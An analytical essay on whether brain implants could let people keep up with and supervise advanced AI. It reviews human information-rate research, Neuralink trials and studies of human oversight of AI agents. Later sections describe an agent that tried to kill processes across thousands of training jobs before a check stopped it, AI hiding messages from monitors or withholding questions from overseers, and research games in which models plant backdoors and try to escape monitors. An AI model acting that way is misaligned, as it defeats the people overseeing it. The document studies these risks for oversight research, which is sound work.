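US regulators cleared Neuralink to test its implant in people in 2023, seven years after its founding, and in November 2026 they allowed it to begin LINK, its first pivotal trial, a large study that can support an application for approval. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has not said how many people will take part or when the trial will end. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) gives a planned follow-up of 24 months. If Neuralink operated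 on every participant by the end of 2027, follow-up would finish by the end of 2029 and approval might come in 2030. That approval would cover a device that reads movement signals in people severely paralysed by ALS. Healthy people have much less to gain from brain surgery, so an implant for enhancement would need new trials with stricter safety standards.

Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. The update gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts may be wrong by years, but merger would still be late even if AI reached these milestones five years later than predicted.

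The best reply is that AI could speed up neurotechnology. To some extent it already has, since modern neural networks and language models are a large part of why T15's speech is so accurate. More capable AI might design better proteins, find materials the brain tolerates, or work out what the activity in less understood brain areas means. In *Max Hodak* (Nuwer, 2026), the head of Science Corporation says that AI is "generating accelerating progress" in many fields.

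Hodak also complains in that interview of "multiyear delays" between clear evidence that something is worth trying and getting it to patients. Intelligence alone won't let AI shorten these delays much, because finding out whether an implant is safe after two years takes two years, and a brain needs months to learn a new signal. Governments could relax the rules, or volunteers could go abroad, but people would then be connecting their brains to AI with little idea of the long-term risks.

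The reply also has a timing problem. If it takes very capable AI to build the interface, that AI has to exist before anyone can merge with it. People would have to control it by other means until the interface was ready, and trust its designs for a device that goes into their heads. A long, deliberate slowdown in AI development would change this by giving the hardware time to catch up. Without one, merger could at most help people supervise later AI systems.

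## How fast a person can take in and act on information

Even if the hardware arrived in time, an implant with a million working connections would help a healthy person only if the brain could send or take in more information than the body's own channels carry. The third premise is therefore that a wider channel raises the usable rate. The best-known argument against this premise cites an estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. The estimate is rough and leaves out much of what the nervous system does, but even the highest credible measurements for deliberate choices are around 50 bits a second, which makes the gain of "many orders of magnitude" that Musk expects unlikely.

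### A typist and a memory champion

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) gathered measurements of human performance from almost a century of research. For each activity, they estimated how many different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that mattered to the task.

An expert typist copying a manuscript types about two words a second, or ten characters at five characters a word. With 32 equally likely keys, that would be 50 bits a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type more slowly than the expert. The New York Times (2024) gives an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, or about four bits a second.

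Memory contests, which involve very little movement, give a similar result. In one event, contestants study a shuffled deck of 52 cards and then recall the order, starting five minutes after they first saw it. A deck can be in 52! orders, or about 2²²⁶, so knowing the order takes about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits a second.

The senses gather information far faster than a person can act on it. A cone, a daylight-vision cell in the eye, can signal about 100 distinguishable levels of light and change about 20 times a second. Zheng and Meister put its capacity at roughly 270 bits a second, which gives the six million cones in one eye about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits a second, so the retina compresses the picture at least tenfold before it leaves the eye. Dividing an input of about a billion bits a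 second by an output of ten gives 100 million, which Zheng and Meister suggest may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

The ratio is somewhat inflated because it compares the eye's capacity with the rate at which a person uses information. Neighbouring cones usually receive almost the same light, so much of what they signal is redundant. But even if an ordinary scene used only a thousandth of the eye's capacity, the eye would still collect about 100,000 times as much information as the person acts on.

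### From 5 to 50 bits a second

The table shows most of Zheng and Meister's estimates.

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising ones and zeros for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
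| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects in a brief picture | 30–50 |

The highest figure comes from a 1956 experiment. Viewers saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries about ten bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits a second. But viewers could keep working on what they had seen after the drawings disappeared, so the rate they could sustain was probably lower.

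The figure for speech depends on whether it is measured in sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) gives 39 bits a second for speech sounds and about 13 for words. The figure for sounds is higher because it includes sounds that a listener could have predicted from the rest of the word or sentence. Zheng and Meister also get 13 when they apply the calculation for typing to someone talking at 160 words a minute.

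A healthy person can already take in text faster than speech, without an implant. The eyes take in seven to nine letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds, which is 28 to 45 bits a second at one bit a letter. People who skim can reach about 60 letters a second, but they understand less.

Other methods also give rates above ten bits a second. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to a sequence of items, and each extra bit of surprise in an item added 32 milliseconds to their reaction time. That is about 31 bits a second, not counting the fixed time needed to see an item and respond. The Tetris figure in the table looks like an error. Zheng and Meister assume 36 possible placements, or 5.2 bits, and three to four pieces a second, which would give 16 to 21 bits a second.

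"10 bits a second" is best read as "between 5 and 50". Zheng and Meister say their estimates are probably reliable to within a factor of two. The exact value within this range hardly matters for the merger argument, because Musk's figure for computers is a trillion bits a second.

### One thought at a time

Zheng and Meister have evidence against Musk's view that people are limited mainly by slow fingers and tongues, a problem an implant could fix. Their best evidence comes from blindfolded cubing, in which a contestant inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In a record attempt in 2023, Tommy Cherry inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds and solved it in a little over seven. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. If hands were the main bottleneck, inspecting the cube should have been much quicker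 than solving it, but it took nearly as long. Cherry had to remember the solution as well as see it, but the card champion had to remember the deck for far longer and was no slower.

Zheng and Meister think a large part of the explanation is that people make deliberate choices one at a time, even though the senses process thousands of things in parallel. When two tasks compete, the response to the second waits until the brain has dealt with the first. At a party you can follow one conversation but not five, though all five reach your ears. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would give them a big advantage. People can walk and talk at the same time because walking needs few deliberate choices.

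A maze experiment suggests that people process information in sequence even when this makes them less accurate. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, the best strategy was to keep updating the odds of four exits at once. Participants instead broke the problem into stages and sometimes reconsidered, imperfectly, an option they had rejected. The researchers suspected that people could not follow several streams of evidence in parallel, a limit earlier studies had found.

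Nobody knows why people process information so slowly. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the cause, since a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions much as a monkey does, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. One idea is that the first nervous systems steered animals towards food. An animal can take only one path at a time, so its brain didn't need several plans at once, and human thought may have inherited that design. Meister also suggests, in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that the brain needs so many neurons to keep switching which few bits it extracts. For example, a driver looks from the mirror to the speedometer to the road, and each glance is a different task.

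Because the cause is unknown, nobody can say whether an implant could remove the limit, and engineers can't plan one that would. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who gave feedback on the paper, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

### The "Musk illusion"

Many people feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they can say or type, which Zheng and Meister call the Musk illusion. At 10 bits a second, a person could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second. Zheng and Meister think this makes it feel as if all of those things were happening at once, when they actually happen one at a time. Similarly, a whole scene seems sharp because any part becomes sharp when you look at it, even though the edges of your view are always blurry.

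"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, however many electrodes connected the two, and that he could just use a telephone instead.

The record speeds so far fit this prediction. Neuralink's speech implant produces 75 words a minute, which is about six bits a second by the calculation used for the typist, or half the rate of a phone conversation. Neuralink's best cursor users have passed 10 bits a second. But these results don't test the prediction properly, because the implants decode attempts to speak or move. As they improve, they should approach the body's speed whether or not the brain can send information faster than that.

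Zheng and Meister apply the same reasoning to medical implants and suggest alternatives that don't need surgery. They suggest that a computer should recognise the objects and people around a blind user and describe them aloud, since people extract only a few bits a second from what they see. Meister helped develop such a device in 2018. For most paralysed people, who can still speak, they recommend dictation and a few voice commands to a robot that infers the rest.

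The advice is sensible for many tasks, such as finding a door or reading a label. Its weakness is that the software, not the user, decides what to describe. A sighted person may use only ten bits of a scene, but they choose which ten and can switch to others with a glance. A blind person who relies on a spoken description gets the ten bits the software selected and has to ask for others. A wide input can therefore be valuable even to someone who uses a tiny part of it at any moment.

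This is a good argument for a wide channel, but healthy eyes already provide one. A person can look at any part of a screen full of information about an AI system. An advocate of merger would have to show that an implant lets people choose from useful information that a screen can't display.

### What the estimate leaves out

Every figure in the table depends on a decision about which differences in behaviour to count. If you scratch your toe, a camera could record the movement to the nearest centimetre or the nearest thousandth of a millimetre, and the finer measurement would yield more bits. Zheng and Meister deal with this by giving the person a task. They define the information rate as

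*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*),

where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the task and everything the person has done so far. The second term removes random variation. Whether a typist holds a key for 91 or 92 milliseconds makes no difference to the text, so it counts as noise.

This approach is reasonable, but its answer depends on the task. Suppose a pianist plays ten notes a second, each at one of four chosen levels of loudness. If those levels were equally likely and independent, loudness would add 20 bits a second, with no equivalent in typing. The true figure would be lower, because pianists practise whole phrases rather than choosing each note afresh. Still, most of the activities in the table have a short list of right answers, which may hide some of what people can do. Zheng and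 Meister leave out dancing and dreaming because nobody knows how to score them.

Even a computer mouse gives different results in different tests. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 to 6 bits a second for the mouse, compared with the 8 to 10 that Neuralink treats as typical. The Brainfingers controller, which needs no surgery, reached less than half a bit a second.

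Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who later co-wrote a published reply to the paper, objects that the estimate omits unconscious control. Standing, walking and recovering from a trip require the nervous system to process a steady stream of signals about the body. *Sensory Feedback and the Dynamic Control of Movement* (Goulding, Bollu and Büschges, 2025) describes how the pathways for these signals are integrated into the circuits that produce movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including these signals would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He is surely right about the nervous system as a whole. But he also called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, and judging an AI's plan is a conscious task.

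Zheng and Meister also consider whether people learn a great deal unconsciously. They give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to a narrower range of angles. Narrowing that range from 180 degrees to about 40 takes only log₂(180/40), or roughly two bits. This shows that a large change in the brain can reflect very little information, but it is only one kind of learning. Children also pick up the grammar and accent of a language without studying them, and that seems unlikely to amount to only a handful of bits.

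Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, replies in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He accepts that people decide at no more than about 50 bits a second. A modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person decides to do at that rate. He also gives evidence that the mind limits what the body can do. Describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second if you track 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each, ten times a second. And although your two hands and your mouth can move at once, you can't write a different sentence with each hand while saying a third.

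Angle still thinks implants need high data rates, because an implant has to record a lot of brain activity to find the few bits that matter. Similarly, a speed camera has to take a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle is right about this, which is why T15's electrodes collect millions of samples a second to produce a few words. But the implant's need for capacity is not evidence that its owner could use more bits.

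His other argument is about experience. In an imaginary fairground game, a player sees pictures and throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat and the right hoop for a dog. Each choice carries one bit of information, so a paralysed player could play by saying "left" or "right" to a robot, but would miss the throw, the feel of the ball and most of the fun. Angle has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company sells high data rates, but many people who have lost their sight or movement would probably agree with him. The argument is a good reason to build better implants for them, but it doesn't support merger as a way to control AI, which depends on what people can understand and decide.

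### Whether the limit applies without the body

In every activity in the table, people take in information through the eyes or ears and respond with the hands or voice. A merged brain would bypass both steps, so perhaps it has a faster stream of thought that no behavioural test could detect.

A few tests nearly eliminate the body's role. In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If 20 answers are usually enough, the first player was choosing among about a million things, which amounts to 20 bits. Choosing takes a few seconds, so even this silent choice runs at 10 bits a second or less. The estimate is crude because players may not choose as fast as they can.

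Silent counting provides a more direct comparison. In three experiments reported in *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people counted aloud and silently for the same length of time. Those who counted faster aloud also tended to count faster silently, and people got further silently in only one experiment. If speaking were holding back much faster thought, people should have counted much further silently in all three. But silent counting may still follow the rhythm of speech, so these results can't rule out faster thought that involves no words.

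An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would read from brain areas that deal with plans or meanings rather than movement, and test how fast a practised user can deliberately communicate on a task with right and wrong answers. A rate of, say, 200 bits a second, which no implant has come close to, would refute Zheng and Meister's prediction.

Until then, the best guess is that bypassing the body would help somewhat, but not dramatically. Reading and speaking already reach 30 or 40 bits a second by generous estimates, so an implant that always worked at that rate would be a few times faster than typing. Musk puts peak human bandwidth at about 100 bits a second, which would allow a tenfold gain over his figure for phone typing.

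### Why early gains can be large and later ones small

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, separates three things that people call bandwidth: interface capacity; decodable information, which is what software can work out from the recorded activity; and confirmed expression, which is what the person means to communicate and would stand behind. This distinction offers a way to reconcile the impressive progress in implants with how slowly people take in and act on information.

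In today's devices, the rates of raw recording, decodable information and confirmed expression can differ widely. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that Neuralink's implant records about 200 million bits a second but can send out only about one million without using too much power. Neuralink had hoped to compress the data 200-fold without losing anything. Later analysis put the limit below tenfold because the recordings are full of random noise, which doesn't compress, so the implant has to discard some of the signal. The 200 bits a second that Paradromics got from sheep was decodable information, and the cursor-control records of around 10 bits a second come closest to confirmed expression.

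Jiang argues that the three grow at different rates. For someone who can't move or speak, a better interface removes most of the delay, so the early gains are large. After that, the limit is increasingly the time a person needs to form and confirm an intention.

This limit quickly becomes the main one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a paralysed person needs half a second to decide on each word and 4.5 seconds to spell it out with a slow device.

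| Speed of the device | Time to decide | Time to express | Total | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 s | 4.5 s | 5.0 s | – |
| 10 times faster | 0.5 s | 0.45 s | 0.95 s | 5.3 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.5 s | 0.045 s | 0.545 s | 1.7 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.5 s | 0.0045 s | 0.505 s | 1.1 times |

A healthy person starts near the second row, because the mouth and hands already produce words almost as fast as the person chooses them. In this example, even an instantaneous link would make that person less than twice as fast.

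Having to confirm what an implant decodes also limits a person's speed, because the brain prepares far more than it expresses. Several candidate words may be active in the language areas at once. A person may prepare a movement and then cancel it, or feel an irritation they would never voice. As implants record more, they will pick up more of these half-formed states, and the user will have more to accept or reject. Kunz and colleagues encountered an early version of this problem when their decoder picked up silent counting.

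Software can reduce the work by predicting what the user wants, which Jiang considers a real gain in communication. But the software then makes more of the choices, as with Kenneth's Grok agent.

Jiang also gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that a much faster stream of intentions exists. Mammal brains vary several thousandfold in volume, but their main electrical rhythms run at similar speeds. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles help set this pace, since they contract in much the same way in all mammals and a brain gains nothing by issuing commands faster than the body can follow. If so, human thought is timed to suit the body, and disconnecting the body would not speed it up. This argument is suggestive at best, because abstract thought might have escaped that constraint, and Jiang accepts that experiments would have to measure the size of any hidden stream.

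The paper makes an argument without new data and doesn't identify where the curve flattens. It improves on the telephone prediction by explaining why a tenfold gain for a paralysed person is poor evidence of a tenfold gain for anyone else.

### Why nobody can upload a skill

Merger might also be worthwhile if an implant could write knowledge into the brain instead of speeding up conversation. Jiang thinks this won't work for physical skills, because they don't exist in the brain alone.

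Suppose a device recorded an expert pianist's brain activity and reproduced it exactly in a beginner. The commands would suit the expert's hands, but the beginner's fingers have a different length and strength, and the beginner has a different sense of where they are. The expert also corrects each note by touch and sound, using predictions learned from years of mistakes, and the beginner's brain would make different predictions. Similarly, a cyclist balances by constantly correcting small errors, which depend on the rider's weight, the bicycle and the road, rather than by replaying a fixed set of commands.

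Stimulation could still help people learn faster, for example by giving clearer feedback or encouraging the right connections to change. But they would still have to practise with their own bodies. The cursor experiments support this view, since the monkeys took days to produce new patterns of activity even with constant feedback.

Jiang deliberately leaves aside facts and abstract concepts, which someone supervising an AI would mostly need. Such knowledge depends less on the body, so the argument about pianists doesn't apply. Storage space in the brain shouldn't be an obstacle either. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who learned at 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than four gigabytes, while the brain's connections could in principle store tens of thousands of gigabytes.

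It is hard to know what to write into a person's memory, because a new fact has to connect to things the person already knows, and each brain stores those in its own way. To add the idea of a derivative, a device would have to find that person's ideas of slope, speed and limit and change the right connections among them. Nobody knows how to do this for even one fact. Sending the fact through the senses avoids the problem because the brain makes the connections itself, but the person learns no faster than usual.

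### The bonobo comparison

In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, a response to investors in consumer brain implants, Serruya objects more broadly that giving people more channels for information would not make them cleverer, just as "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". Bonobos and people have similar eyes, ears and hands, so information enters and leaves their brains at roughly similar rates. People can do algebra because their brains are organised differently, with larger frontal areas and circuits for language.

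The comparison is imperfect because bonobos have much less control over their voices than people do, so the outputs aren't really equal. Input also matters, since deaf children who go without any language in their early years can struggle for the rest of their lives, even though they have human brains. Good input is therefore necessary for human intelligence, but the bonobo shows that it isn't sufficient.

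A supporter of merger could answer that the AI would supply the missing organisation, so the combined system would be cleverer even if the person were not. Serruya's proposal is somewhat similar in that it calls for an additional system that develops alongside the brain over time. But if most of the intelligence is in the AI, and the person contributes perhaps 10 to 50 bits a second, almost all of the combined system's intelligence would come from the AI, which is the part people hoped to control.

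## Whether a wider channel would let people supervise advanced AI

A person who contributes 10 to 50 bits a second could still control a much faster AI if they were the right bits. The merger argument's fourth premise is that a higher usable rate would improve supervision. An interface might help a little by speeding up the exchange of information and commands, but people who oversee AI today mostly fail for other reasons, such as losing concentration or being unable to tell when the AI is wrong. AI checkers handle the volume of AI output better than people do and need no implant, although they also have serious weaknesses.

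### What a supervisor does

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, asks to run a command that deletes old files. The supervisor has to read the command, understand which files it covers, judge whether anyone still needs them, and intervene if someone does.

An interface could speed up the first step only if electrodes delivered information faster than healthy eyes, which no device has done. It might speed up the last step by detecting the intention to stop before the hand moves, but that would save only a fraction of a second. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of programs, which would have shut down hundreds of chips in the middle of training runs. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. If software holds every dangerous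 action until someone approves it, the supervisor doesn't need fast reactions.

An overseer has to understand and judge information after it arrives. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer has to keep in mind, including the agent's goals, its plan, and its past and current actions. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose one tool over another, can be impossible to answer in practice. A faster channel would deliver more of the agent's records without explaining them.

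In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result, but they found its code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reading faster would help little with setting limits and planning, because the agent has not yet produced much to read.

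### A hundred agents and one reader

The amount of text is still a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 agents each write 50 tokens a second. A token is a chunk of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so the agents together produce about 3,750 words a second. A person reads about four words a second, or 0.1% of that. With an implant that let them read ten times faster, they would still read only about 1%.

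About 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) of the agents' output would cancel a tenfold gain. If output doubled every year, the gain would last a little over three years. Someone with enough computers could also cancel it in an afternoon by running 1,000 agents instead of 100.

A real project gives lower figures but leads to much the same conclusion. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun, and Anthropic now owns it. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing 1,300 lines of code a minute at their peak. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the total output as 690 million tokens. That averages roughly 540 words a second over the 11 days, though the conversion is inexact because code doesn't divide neatly into words.

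| | Invented example | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| AI output, in words a second | 3,750 | about 540 |
| Share one person could read | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Share with a tenfold faster reader | 1% | 7% |

Both columns are calculated for a person who never sleeps. Such a person would take about four years to read everything the agents wrote for Bun, or five months at ten times the speed.

Sumner didn't try to read all the code. The work began with about three hours of discussion with Claude on how to translate common patterns in the code, followed by a trial on three files before the full set of 1,448. One agent wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught several bugs that an ordinary automatic check had missed, including one that would have released the same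 memory twice.

Sumner also monitored and corrected the process. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began interfering with one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude add a rule against the commands responsible, so one short instruction changed every agent's behaviour.

Anthropic reports that the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before it replaced the old one. Nineteen new faults appeared afterwards, and the company says it has fixed them all. But a translation is unusually easy to supervise, because the original shows what the program should do. Bun's tests make about a million checks, and nothing comparable exists for a new research plan or advice on running a country.

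### Why a constant advantage may not last

The arithmetic supports niplav's main objection, that an interface would multiply a person's speed by a fixed amount while AI kept improving. But a temporary advantage can still be valuable. If researchers needed two more years to solve alignment, a tool that helped them for three would be enough. niplav answers that the people making AI more capable would probably use the same implants, so both kinds of work would speed up. The implants would help safety work more than capabilities work only if safety researchers had them first, or if they made people wiser as well as faster.

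A second argument is that competition would favor removing the person once an AI is better than people at most of a task. Until then, the AI limits how much the pair can do. Afterward, the person slows the work down, because the AI has to wait for them and translate increasingly unfamiliar concepts into human ones, so a company would get more done without them.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI does a piece of work in six minutes and a person takes an hour to review it. Skipping the review makes the whole process 11 times faster. If an implant cuts the review to six minutes, skipping it only doubles the speed, which is much less tempting. But if the AI also becomes ten times faster, skipping the review makes the process 11 times faster again.

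Governments could resist this pressure by requiring human oversight, as the EU's AI Act is designed to do for high-risk systems. If interfaces made reviewers faster, such a rule would be easier to follow, but it would still become harder to follow as AI improved.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expresses a similar limit in a simple model. It assumes that a decision is truly a person's own only if their brain does the processing that settles it. Call the brain's capacity Φ and the flow of information between the brain and the machine *F*. The brain has to handle that flow, so *F* can't exceed Φ. The capacity for genuine consent is then

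*I* = *g*(Φ, *F*) ≤ *g*(Φ, Φ),

where *g* rises with both quantities. The upper limit doesn't depend on the machine, so beyond a certain point a better machine adds nothing. AI ability grows exponentially in the model and eventually passes the limit. Kitamura's proposed solution is to add lab-grown brain tissue, which would count as part of the person's brain but might change who they are.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the model can't show that the assumption is true. The model also doesn't specify how much consent a supervisor needs to give. A fixed capacity is a problem only if the number of decisions requiring a person grows with the AI's output, and supporters of merger can argue that this number doesn't have to grow.

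### A few well-chosen decisions

A head of government reads almost nothing of what the civil service writes. Advisers reduce months of work to a few options, and choosing one of four takes two bits. Supervising AI could work the same way. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats overseeing many agents as a problem of dividing scarce human attention, with rules about which decisions an agent must pass to a person.

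Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that fewer and larger decisions work better. Users refuse 3% of the agent's requests to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. At those rates, a yes-or-no answer carries only about 0.2 bits of information for a single action and nearly one bit for a plan, about five times as much. Plans may just give people more to disagree with, but the 97% approval rate for single actions suggests that many users click without reading.

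Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and that rate did not decline.

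Those commands were short enough to read in seconds, so the problem was the testers' attention, and a wider channel would hardly have helped. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to show that its software needs fewer interruptions. Willison accepts that constant approvals wear people out, but he notes that the automatic check still missed 11% and wants more independent confirmation of its safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

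With experience, users seem to find that approving every action doesn't work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. The agent also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which gives people a chance to correct it without watching constantly.

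The comparison with a head of government is weaker if the AI under supervision decides which questions reach people, because it can withhold the important ones. Advisers also filter what reaches a leader, but the leader can check by consulting rival advisers, reading the press or asking for the original documents. Supervision by a few well-chosen bits therefore needs a filter that people can trust, and an implant doesn't supply one.

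### Better memory or reasoning

An interface might instead enlarge a person's memory or reasoning. niplav compares this to writing, which did much more for human thought than speed up communication. Someone who could hold an entire plan in mind might notice that step 300 contradicts step 3. A person connected to an AI might also follow its reasoning as it happened and catch the AI trying to hide a message in it.

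This is a better argument for merger than faster reading, because it addresses understanding and judging. It could also change what kind of supervision is possible, which would weaken the objection about constant factors. But nobody has shown how to build such a device, and today's implants give the user no extra working memory.

Where the extra thinking took place would also matter. If a computer connected to the brain stored the plan and found the contradiction, the person would have to trust it much as they would trust an AI assistant that showed the same warning on a screen. To judge the AI more independently, they would have to understand the contradiction themselves.

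### How well people and AI work together

Hundreds of experiments have tested whether a person and an AI working together do better than either does alone. The experiments involve no implants, but they show whether human judgement adds anything when the AI is better at the task than the person.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, covering 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only small samples. The table gives average differences, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). A positive number means people and AI did better together.

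| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the better partner working alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis allow a comparison with the better partner, and results varied widely between experiments.

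In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended mainly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

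Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. People who are worse at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions. On most subjects, a person connected to a far more capable AI would be in the same position as the hotel-review judges, and a faster link wouldn't help them judge when to disagree.

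These experiments measured task performance, not safety. A supervisor who lowers accuracy from 73% to 69% might still be worth having if they prevent one disaster. The results are therefore stronger evidence that competition will push people out than that human supervisors are useless. Probably few of the experiments involved an AI that was trying to deceive anyone, so they may also make supervising a misaligned system look easier than it would be.

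People may work better with AI if they have a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies from the 2024 paper and found that only 10 of the 74 told participants whether the answers were right. When participants received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human–AI pair tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better of the two, by about the same amount. Only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations, and no study had compared feedback with no feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

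Feedback is a much cheaper way to improve supervision than brain surgery. But it requires someone to know the right answer, and for an AI's most advanced work, perhaps nobody does, or the answer may become clear only years later.

In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This evidence is exploratory, but it doesn't favour merger, which would combine the two into one agent instead of giving each a separate job.

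Supervisors can also become less capable over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest job, taking over when the machine fails, while removing the practice they need to do it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, and cite early evidence that people who rely on AI lose skills and think less critically. They recommend deliberate pauses, rotating supervisors and having people keep practising the work themselves. Merger aims to make the AI's conclusions arrive effortlessly and feel like one's own, which would remove the pauses in which a person might notice a mistake.

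### Using AI to check AI

In scalable oversight, people use AI to help them supervise other AI. If the number of agents writing code doubles, a company can double the number of agents reviewing it, as long as it can pay for the computing, but it can't copy a person with an implant.

AI checkers may still fail against a much more capable system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between the checker and the system it checks. Language models played four games, each between a "Guard" that tries to keep control and a "Houdini" that tries to escape it.

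- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge has to decide which of two opposing debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the program for it.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

The team rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

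*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as Houdini has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The team gave each model separate ratings for playing Guard and playing Houdini, and compared these with its general ability. In Debate, for example, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

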